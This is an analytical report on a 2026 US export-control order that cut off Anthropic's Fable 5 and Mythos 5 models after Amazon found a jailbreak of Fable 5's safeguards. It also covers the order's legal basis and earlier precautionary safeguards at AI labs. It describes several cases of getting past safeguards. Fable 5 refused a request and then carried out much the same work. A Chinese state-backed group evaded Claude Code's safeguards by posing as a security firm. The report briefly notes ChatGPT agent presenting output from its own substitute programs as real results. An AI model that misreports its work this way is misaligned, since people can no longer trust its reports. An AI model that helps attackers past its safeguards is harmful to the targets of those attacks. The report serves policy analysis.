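The letter required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. It applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Press reports differ on how much it explained. A Bloomberg report in News Times (2026) says that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which relies on Reuters, says the letter noted a risk that military intelligence users in China,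 Russia or elsewhere would deploy the models. The letter seems to have named a general danger without saying what had made it urgent that afternoon, which fits Anthropic's complaint that it contained no specific details.

Anthropic could not check nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off every customer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Breaking Defense that the administration must have known a total shutdown was the company's only option.

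### The two accounts

Officials gave their side to reporters over the next few days, and David Sacks, by then an adviser to the president, gave the administration's account in a post on X on Saturday. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied in its published statement and through people close to the company. The administration's and Anthropic's accounts differ on most of the important points.

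| Question | Officials | Anthropic or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the two sides talk before the order? | For hours, starting early on Friday | The company had no warning before a call that gave it 90 minutes |
| What did officials ask for? | A fix, or the withdrawal of the model | Withdrawal within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem |
| Did Anthropic refuse? | Yes, it dismissed the problem and would not fix it | No, it never refused to fix anything |
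| Was Amodei available? | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| What was the evidence? | Amazon's findings, which officials regarded as proof | A spoken description of one narrow jailbreak |
| What did the bypass unlock? | Dangerous cyber capabilities | Nothing that other public models could not do |

The disagreement over timing may be smaller than it looks. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, and Amodei spent part of that time talking to officials, so even on Anthropic's timetable the officials could truthfully say they had tried for hours. The claim that talks began early on Friday is harder to reconcile with that timetable. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relies mainly on Politico, puts the effort at around 24 hours, but that would mean it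 began shortly after Jassy's first call.

The two sides disagree about a refusal, but they could also be describing the same conversation. Both agree that Amodei told officials the bypass was not serious. Arguing that there is little to fix can easily sound like refusing to fix it, especially to officials who already distrust the speaker. Still, Anthropic left both models running after the deadline. A temporary pause would have cost it some sales but might have prevented the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would have.

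Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence is accurate but incomplete. By Friday night, the company had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order and had checked whether other models could match the results. It could not know whether officials had more evidence, and if they did, they gave Anthropic no chance to respond to it.

Concern about Chinese access to Mythos may have been another reason for the order. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), one unnamed person said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Fortune's summary says the group was suspected of using Amazon's jailbreak, which is more specific than the claim in Albergotti's updated article. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak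 and the controls. A confirmed theft or intrusion would have justified an emergency order much better than Amazon's finding, but this was a suspicion reported by a single source, and Albergotti could not establish where the White House had got it.

Officials also gave inconsistent conditions for ending the restriction. On Friday one of them told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). On Saturday Sacks said Fable 5 could return as soon as Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic could work on the second condition but had no way to meet the first.

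Sacks also denied that the Pentagon dispute had played any part. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, told Breaking Defense that the order "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta", even if Amazon's finding was a legitimate concern. The evidence for a vendetta is circumstantial, but the earlier quarrels help explain why officials gave so little weight to Anthropic's assurances. Anthropic had created some of that distrust by adding users to the Mythos list before telling the government.

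### From shutdown to restoration

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Over that weekend a group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. Bracy counts nearly 80 of them, while Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) counts more than a hundred, perhaps because more people signed later. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging future jailbreaks.

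On Friday 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk of the model reaching the wrong users, and that appropriate safeguards were now in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington had asked for that limit, so by then the government was no longer treating Anthropic as the only source of risk.

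The government lifted the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June, after Anthropic added a new safeguard and promised closer cooperation. Fable 5 was back online the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating over access to Mythos 5 for its other domestic and foreign partners. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

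The order in which the government released the models is odd if Amazon's finding was the only reason for the controls. Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, whereas Anthropic protected Mythos 5 mainly by choosing who could use it. Yet the government restricted both models and released the less guarded Mythos 5 first, to users the government had approved. That makes more sense if officials were also worried about who was on Anthropic's list of users.

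### What later testing found

In Anthropic's published tests, the weaker models that found the same flaws included its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic said that every model it tried could also reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. It named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product in the middle of a dispute, so outside confirmation matters. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, provides some. Unlike most of the people arguing about Amazon's report, she had read it, at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day, and that a person had to carry out several steps by hand to turn the model's answers into working test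 scripts. Anthropic chose her, and she signed the open letter against the order, but she also sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees.

Anthropic's descriptions of the finding changed slightly. Its 12 June statement mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the planted ones, and on 30 June it added that Fable 5 had demonstrated an exploit. The omission of the exploit is relevant because Anthropic later listed writing exploits among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block, and treated finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk. A demonstration exploit that every small model can write may be harmless, but a government official would reasonably want to know about it.

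The tests did not show whether the bypass would also work on hard targets, where Mythos-level skill would make a difference, as officials feared. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such skill, but its published comparisons cover only the results in Amazon's report. A better test would have used the bypass on difficult, unfamiliar code and compared Fable 5 with the weaker models and with Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. If Fable 5 had kept refusing or had done no better than the weaker models, the government's main worry would have had much less support.

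The government helped Anthropic train the new classifier against the reported technique. Anthropic says the less than 1% that gets through is too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Anthropic gave no figure for how many more harmless coding requests the classifier now stops. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was wrong if she meant that nobody could block it, but right that defenders would be worse off. After the model returned, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

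According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If that summary is fair, it is awkward for the government, because it covers the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick sent his letter. But the wording is Anthropic's, and it describes the safeguards in general, which could still have had one serious gap.

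### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. That figure measures the model's reach but overstates the harm, because the model had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models stayed online. Most ordinary users lost an improvement rather than something they had come to depend on.

Security teams probably lost more. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had been given access to Mythos, and many of these organisations ran important infrastructure or defended other people's systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using it to find flaws and test their defences in the short time before attackers had equally good tools. Some users could fall back on the earlier preview version. A source in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5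 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) thought the NSA might be able to do the same.

Allies lost access without warning. South Korean government agencies and companies had only just joined Project Glasswing (Park, 2026, *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said that hospitals had been piloting Fable 5. Politicians in France argued that a country that depends on foreign technology can be cut off from it overnight. They already wanted Europe to build its own AI, and the order gave them a strong example.

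This also worked against the administration's own programme to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to the people making decisions (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Customers who fear a sudden cut-off have a reason to find another supplier, and Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) suggested that Chinese models might benefit. Such losses can last much longer than eighteen days and are nearly impossible to measure.

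The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965bn, because its share listing was ahead and rivals were competing for the same customers. It also barred the company's foreign staff from using the models they worked on. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why any company would volunteer its next model for government testing if a result it disputed could lead to such an order. If developers do become less open, officials will have less information with which to assess the next report of a dangerous capability.

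There is very little evidence of benefits to weigh against these harms. The public evidence includes no attack that used the bypass. That may mean the shutdown prevented attacks, or that there were none to prevent.

### Three ways to judge the order

Nobody disputes that the bypass worked, but critics argue that it would have helped an attacker very little, which makes the order a false positive. Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration, and the order left almost all of them on sale. One of them came from China, where an American export control has no force. An attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to another model that evening, which under the decision rule makes an expensive global shutdown very hard to justify. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had recently used a less capable Claude model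 to take over a machine with ransomware. If he is right, the order left attackers with many other models they could use.

But officials had to decide on 12 June, before anyone had published those tests. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. Amazon, which had strong financial reasons to keep quiet, reported that the safeguards had failed. Other companies called with concerns, and the NSA had looked at the finding and apparently agreed. The main objections came from Anthropic, which would lose money from a shutdown and had recently surprised officials over who was using Mythos. Officials could not know whether the bypass was a small gap or the first sign of a large one, and they would probably have been criticized for waiting if a self-spreading attack had started that weekend. They could expect little disruption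 from withdrawing a model that was three days old, and they say they asked for a voluntary withdrawal first.

This is a respectable case for a pause of a day or two, but a weaker defence of the order itself. Rerunning Amazon's prompts on other models takes hours, and Amodei told officials on Friday what they would find. While they checked, officials could have asked Anthropic to block the technique, watch for it and suspend Fable 5's security features, and they could have left Mythos 5 with its vetted partners. Instead they imposed controls on both models with no end date and kept them in place long after the first questions should have had answers. By the Tuesday impasse, Anthropic's engineers had been in Washington for two days. Officials may have learned something in that time that justified two more weeks of controls, but they have not said what.

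Anthropic's view is that Amazon found a real but minor problem. The company has an obvious interest in calling it minor, but it has good evidence. The technique reached only into the classifiers' safety margin, it took manual work to use, and Moussouris, who had read the report, thought it was ordinary defensive practice. The finding was still worth reporting, because Fable 5 had refused a request and then done much the same thing, which Anthropic thought serious enough to train a new classifier. On this view, Amazon was right to tell Anthropic about the gap, Anthropic was right to fix it, and the government should have let them handle it. The lack of a test on hard targets weakens this view, because a technique that has produced only minor results so far may produce worse ones when somebody more skilled uses it.

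On the public evidence, the finding was real but minor, so treating it as an emergency was a false positive. The officials' alarm on the first night was not unreasonable, because they had little information, risked a serious mistake whether or not they acted, and had been warned by a source that had much to lose by warning them. Keeping both models restricted for two weeks is much harder to defend. The NSA's review could change this judgement if it found that the bypass gave access to abilities that no other public model had. Officials could have shown that review to Anthropic's engineers, or to a few outside experts with security clearance, without publishing anything an attacker could use.

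## The legal basis of the June 2026 order and why it was short-lived

In June 2026 the United States had no statute for taking an unsafe AI model off the market, so officials used export control law. Until then, as Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government had applied that law to AI almost entirely through limits on chips.

### How a letter to one company became a worldwide shutdown

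The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of commodities, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters apply for a licence to export them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were not on the list. A Biden administration rule had added the weights of advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule.

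BIS can fill such a gap by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it publishes a broader rule.

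Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

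The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of a protected group such as refugees. If the order had covered only users abroad, Anthropic could have tried to block foreign internet addresses. But R Street, a Washington think tank, pointed out that no location filter can exclude a foreign engineer in a San Francisco office.

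Applying for licences was not a quick solution, because under BIS rules officials review such applications with "a presumption of denial". Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it gave access to an unauthorised person, so switching the models off for everyone was the only safe way to comply.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export law could apply to a model's weights, its answers or its use. Rozenshtein considers the weights the easiest case, because anyone who has them can run the model. But Fable 5's weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including people the company needed to fix the bypass. The restriction on foreign staff had the firmest legal basis of any part of the order, and the government dropped some of it early. Mayer Brown reports that Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's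 foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

Ordinary customers send questions and get answers over the internet, and BIS had for years treated the remote use of software as a service. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use is not an export unless the user receives the underlying technology or source code. All three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, and critics took this as a sign that BIS had no such authority. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove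 doubt about a power that an agency may already have.

The government's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. If access lets a rival rebuild the model's abilities, it starts to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. Giving a foreign person in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count when the possibility of reverse engineering does not. The risk of distillation might justify a limit on accounts that send millions of questions, but it is a poor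 reason to cut off people who use the model for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

A control on the model's answers would avoid the argument about release, because users do receive the answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and detailed instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers would help someone develop. Rozenshtein adds that concern about dangerous answers justifies a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot stop those answers, which the two sides disputed.

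### Whether export law covers an unsafe product

Export controls restrict who may receive something, but a flaw in a model's safeguards is dangerous no matter who finds it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass under the June order.

The order was also much broader than the danger named in Lutnick's letter. Section 744.22 deals with the military intelligence services of about ten countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The best defence of this breadth is that Chinese intelligence officers will hide their nationality when they sign up. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 companies and government bodies, and that the tool had done 80–90% of the tactical work. The group had got past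 the safeguards by posing as a legitimate security company. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) treats the incident as proof that export rules cannot stop this kind of deception. The incident also supports the government's case, because it is the best public evidence that foreign intelligence services want these models and can get them.

The Act somewhat supports the government's case. Under its statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), one purpose of export controls is to keep items away from people who plan to disrupt critical infrastructure. Officials feared something similar from a jailbroken Fable 5.

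Section 4817 is a weaker basis for the order. It allows interim controls on technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period and consider how the technology is developing abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, acknowledged at the July hearing that there had been no interagency review, so it seems unlikely that these two models had gone through that process. Kessler said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments. This is a reasonable answer for § 744.22, an existing regulation that already allows notices to single companies, but it does not obviously work for § 4817.

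### Free speech

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the order, argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". To protect the free exchange of ideas, Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to block trade in such materials. The Harvard essay says that export control law lacks this limit, but that appears to be wrong, because § 4813(b) of the Act applies the same exemptions to export controls. A court would still have to decide whether a commercial AI model is more like a book or a machine.

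The regulations also exempt software that a company has widely disseminated. The Harvard essay says this exemption could plausibly apply to Anthropic's models. However, Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 without publishing the model, and it had limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

Challengers can also invoke the First Amendment. In the 1990s, programmers sued over limits on sharing encryption code, and some judges accepted that code is a form of speech. But Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the debates that followed settled that the government can control the export of intangible code. The speech argument also carries a risk, because the more challengers stress that a model's answers are useful information, the more easily the government can say that some of those answers are controlled technology.

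### Reasons that nobody published

BIS does not normally publish "is informed" letters, and secrecy makes sense when an explanation would reveal intelligence or teach others the bypass. Hiding the reasons from the company that has to fix the problem is much harder to defend. Under the Act's statement of policy, export controls should be transparent and predictable, and officials should use them only after fully considering the effect on the economy. A court might well treat these as aims rather than enforceable duties. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the shortage of known facts a troubling sign for the rule of law.

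In July, according to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic's favourable summary. If CAISI also wrote a less favourable assessment before 12 June, publishing even a summary of it would greatly strengthen the government's case.

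R Street also objected that the government had been inconsistent. The president's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing for frontier models, and ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for two of them. The government can reply that an executive order does not repeal an Act of Congress, which answers the legal point, but companies had planned their releases around the executive order.

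### The case for acting by letter

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. On this reading, if a jailbreak might give foreign users dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. Writing a regulation would have taken months, and Section 4817 gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control, so Congress clearly expected letters of this kind.

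Hoefer adds that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model adds something new may get that proof too late. The alternative is to restrict any model that has a sensitive ability, even if other models on the market already have it. This test is far easier to apply on a Friday night, because officials do not need to know what every rival model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that somebody could call sensitive, and Hoefer warns that agencies will drift towards the easier test without openly choosing it.

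The authority was plausible on its face, and there was an argument for acting quickly. But urgency does not explain why the letter Lutnick sent on 12 June had no end date. Section 744.22 sets no time limit on these notices, but it does not stop BIS from including one. A two-week expiry clause would have stopped the export just as fast and made officials justify any extension. As a fairer next step, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a temporary classification for all models above a stated technical threshold, so that every developer would know where it stood.

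### What a court could review

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained. That option was unavailable here because Section 4821 of the export control law, which FindLaw reproduces, exempts most decisions under the law from that act's rules on rulemaking and judicial review. Courts can generally still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. A judge could therefore have considered whether using a model is an export, but probably not whether Amazon's finding was serious enough to justify the order.

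Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, which had developers working in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it wanted. No court is known to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

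Judges did rule on a separate measure under different law, the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In a related case, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The conflicting rulings make it hard to predict how a challenge to the June order would have ended, particularly if Anthropic had argued that the order was also retaliation.

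### Why the controls ended after 18 days

The official explanation is that Anthropic made a deal. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes Lutnick's terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to cooperate with officials on technical standards and the release of these and later models, and to report malicious activity. Rinehart thinks the department "strong-armed" the company. Anthropic called the outcome constructive and published a longer list of commitments. It promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work already under way, so it is hard to say how much the government gained.

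The terms fit the official legal grounds poorly. Lutnick said BIS had withdrawn the controls after evaluating the "diversion risks" the models now presented. But blocking one jailbreak technique did not make the underlying model any less useful to a foreign intelligence service, and a promise about future releases does not affect who is using Fable 5 today. A safety regulator might set such conditions. In August, five U.S. senators asked in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) what legal authority allowed officials to demand changes to a model under the threat of an export control.

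Both sides had reasons to settle quickly. Anthropic was losing sales, and Rozenshtein noted in the first days that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. The two sides talked daily, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

Rival models also made the controls harder to justify as the weeks passed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, it had completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. An earlier version of Mythos had succeeded more often, but attackers who lost Fable 5 still had a capable substitute in GPT-5.5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* concludes that this made the restriction difficult to sustain. That is plausible, but no official has given it as a reason, and the government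 responded to the next strong rival, GPT-5.6, by asking OpenAI to limit its release as well.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, and what would end the licence requirement. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. The date may be a coincidence, since the talks with Anthropic were already progressing. The deal is the best-supported explanation for the end of the controls. Pressure from Congress, customers and allies probably made officials more willing to accept it, though the public record does not show by how much.

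### Legal, practical and political durability

An emergency order can fail because a court strikes it down, because it stops working as rivals catch up, or because officials no longer want to defend it. An order that is unlikely to fail for one of these reasons may still fail for another.

The June order seems unlikely to have survived a court challenge as applied to ordinary customers, because BIS would have had to abandon its own published advice about remote access. It seems more likely to have survived as applied to people who could handle the weights. But courts are slow, and here they could review very little, so even a legally weak order can last for weeks. Withdrawing it before a judgment also leaves the government free to claim the same power again. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis of the settlement *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Kessler told the House committee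 that developers who do not follow the voluntary review process now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal".

How long such an order stays useful depends on what else attackers can use. R Street argues that export controls work only on physical goods that inspectors can track. That claim is too strong for a model on its developer's own servers, since Anthropic cut off every user within about five hours. But the order could not separate foreigners from Americans or stop anyone from switching to another model. Congress anticipated the second problem in the Act's statement of policy, which warns that controls by one country are less effective when foreign suppliers widely offer the same item. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5, so a control aimed at those results was nearly useless from the first day. A control on the full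 abilities of Mythos might have been useful for several months, until others caught up.

The order was politically fragile from the start. Members of Congress reacted with scepticism and caution within days, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*, and American security teams and allied governments were among those it most obviously harmed. The five senators later warned that unpredictable cut-offs would push customers towards Chinese models. They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns and did not object to emergency action as such, but they wanted published criteria, notice, a chance for the company to present technical evidence, and a route of appeal. An order with those features would have been easier to defend for longer.

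The US encryption controls of the 1990s lasted for years, though for much of that time their practical effect was limited. Officials classified strong encryption as a munition and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption software. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's lighter controls, once it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics.

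The US first tried to control intrusion software in 2015, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out a change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 41-country agreement on export controls. The agreement had added software for breaking into computer systems to its list in 2013. The proposed rule was worded so vaguely that it covered the tools security companies use to test their clients' defences. The department withdrew it after researchers and companies objected, and issued a revised rule in 2021 that took effect the following year. The vague wording did little damage because officials had asked for comments before they restricted anything. Security professionals made much the same complaint in June 2026, but by then they had already lost access to the models.

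## AI labs that acted before a dangerous capability was confirmed

An AI company does not need a statute to restrict its own model. Its staff can decide to add a filter or cancel a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted models in these ways between May 2025 and September 2026, sometimes before they knew whether the model was dangerous.

### Claude Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" trigger

Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections for models with certain abilities, including the ability to significantly help people with a basic science background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why Claude Opus 4 became the first model to launch with them, in May 2025, although the company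 had not determined that the model needed them.

The policy requires Anthropic to apply the higher level if a model reaches the threshold, and also if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic described the risk as a novice terrorist, like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, getting help with a much more destructive weapon.

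On most of Anthropic's tests, a model that does badly is probably safe, but one that does well may be dangerous or may just be good at tests. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold for dangerous capability usually takes trials with people, which are slower and harder to run. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, its published report on the model's testing, gives mixed results.

| Test | Opus 4's result | Anthropic's threshold |
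|---|---|---|
| Helping people plan how to acquire a bioweapon | 2.53 times the score of people with only the internet | Up to 2.8 is acceptable, 5 or more adds significant risk |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.83 | Below 0.5 clears the model, above 0.8 indicates danger |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | Same as task 1 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
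| Designing virus DNA that gets past screening | No design was both workable and undetected | One such design |

In the planning test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards off scored 63%. The ratio was within Anthropic's own limit, but Anthropic decided it was too close to the limit to clear the model. That was reasonable, because the groups were small and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. However, every participant made critical mistakes, and biosecurity specialists from Deloitte found that the model made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

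Anthropic did not try to estimate the probability that the decision rule calls for, and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the risk cannot be quantified from solid real-world statistics. The "cannot rule out" standard avoids this problem because the developer has to judge only whether the probability is clearly low. The standard works well when the measure has few downsides, since even a low probability then justifies acting. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong precautionary principle does, but Sunstein's objection to that principle is weaker when the result is a filter rather than a ban.

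The trigger depends heavily on the quality of the tests, since a lab with poor tests can never rule out a dangerous capability. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's previous model had already beaten the expert score on one virology test, so the lab can no longer use that test to rule out danger in any better model. As models beat the expert scores on more tests, "cannot rule out" will apply to every new model, whether or not it is dangerous. A trigger that is always met may be acceptable for a filter on weapons questions, but not for a ban on new models.

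### What ASL-3 added and what it cost

Anthropic's main addition was classifiers for a narrow range of content, at first only biological weapons. It exempted some customers from these after checking who they were. It offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for other universal jailbreaks. It also added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy out the weights, which are very large.

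Anthropic had some evidence that such classifiers work. In a public challenge against an earlier version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight, after about 50 hours each. In a separate trial, eight novices used a model with a working jailbreak, eight used a model with no safeguards, and eight had only internet search. The jailbreak group wrote no better plans for acquiring a virus than the internet group, while the group without safeguards did much better. With only eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit, but its design is useful because it tests how much of a model's ability remains after a jailbreak.

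The safeguards required extra computing, which Anthropic called moderate, and blocked some requests from honest users. In one experiment, retraining a classifier on new attacks cut the attackers' success rate from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the share of difficult but harmless biology questions that the classifier blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. Few customers ask such questions, but those who do are often scientists.

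Anthropic called the measure provisional and said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. The announcement gave no date for that decision. The company promised to check at least once a year whether its safeguards were strong enough, but that is a different question from whether the model needs them.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High.

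The lab reasoned that small improvements add up. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and each improvement looked minor on its own, so a lab that waited for one decisive jump might never see one. This is a good argument, because comparing each model only with the one before can miss the cumulative change.

The test results were no clearer than Anthropic's. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It answered four of ten very hard biology questions that relied on searching the literature, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. When it could not run some biological design software, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as real results. Seven outside experts who tried the model thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They were less worried about complete beginners, but thought a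 resourceful novice who kept trying could be a real threat. Even then, the model's mistakes might set a semi-experienced person back by months.

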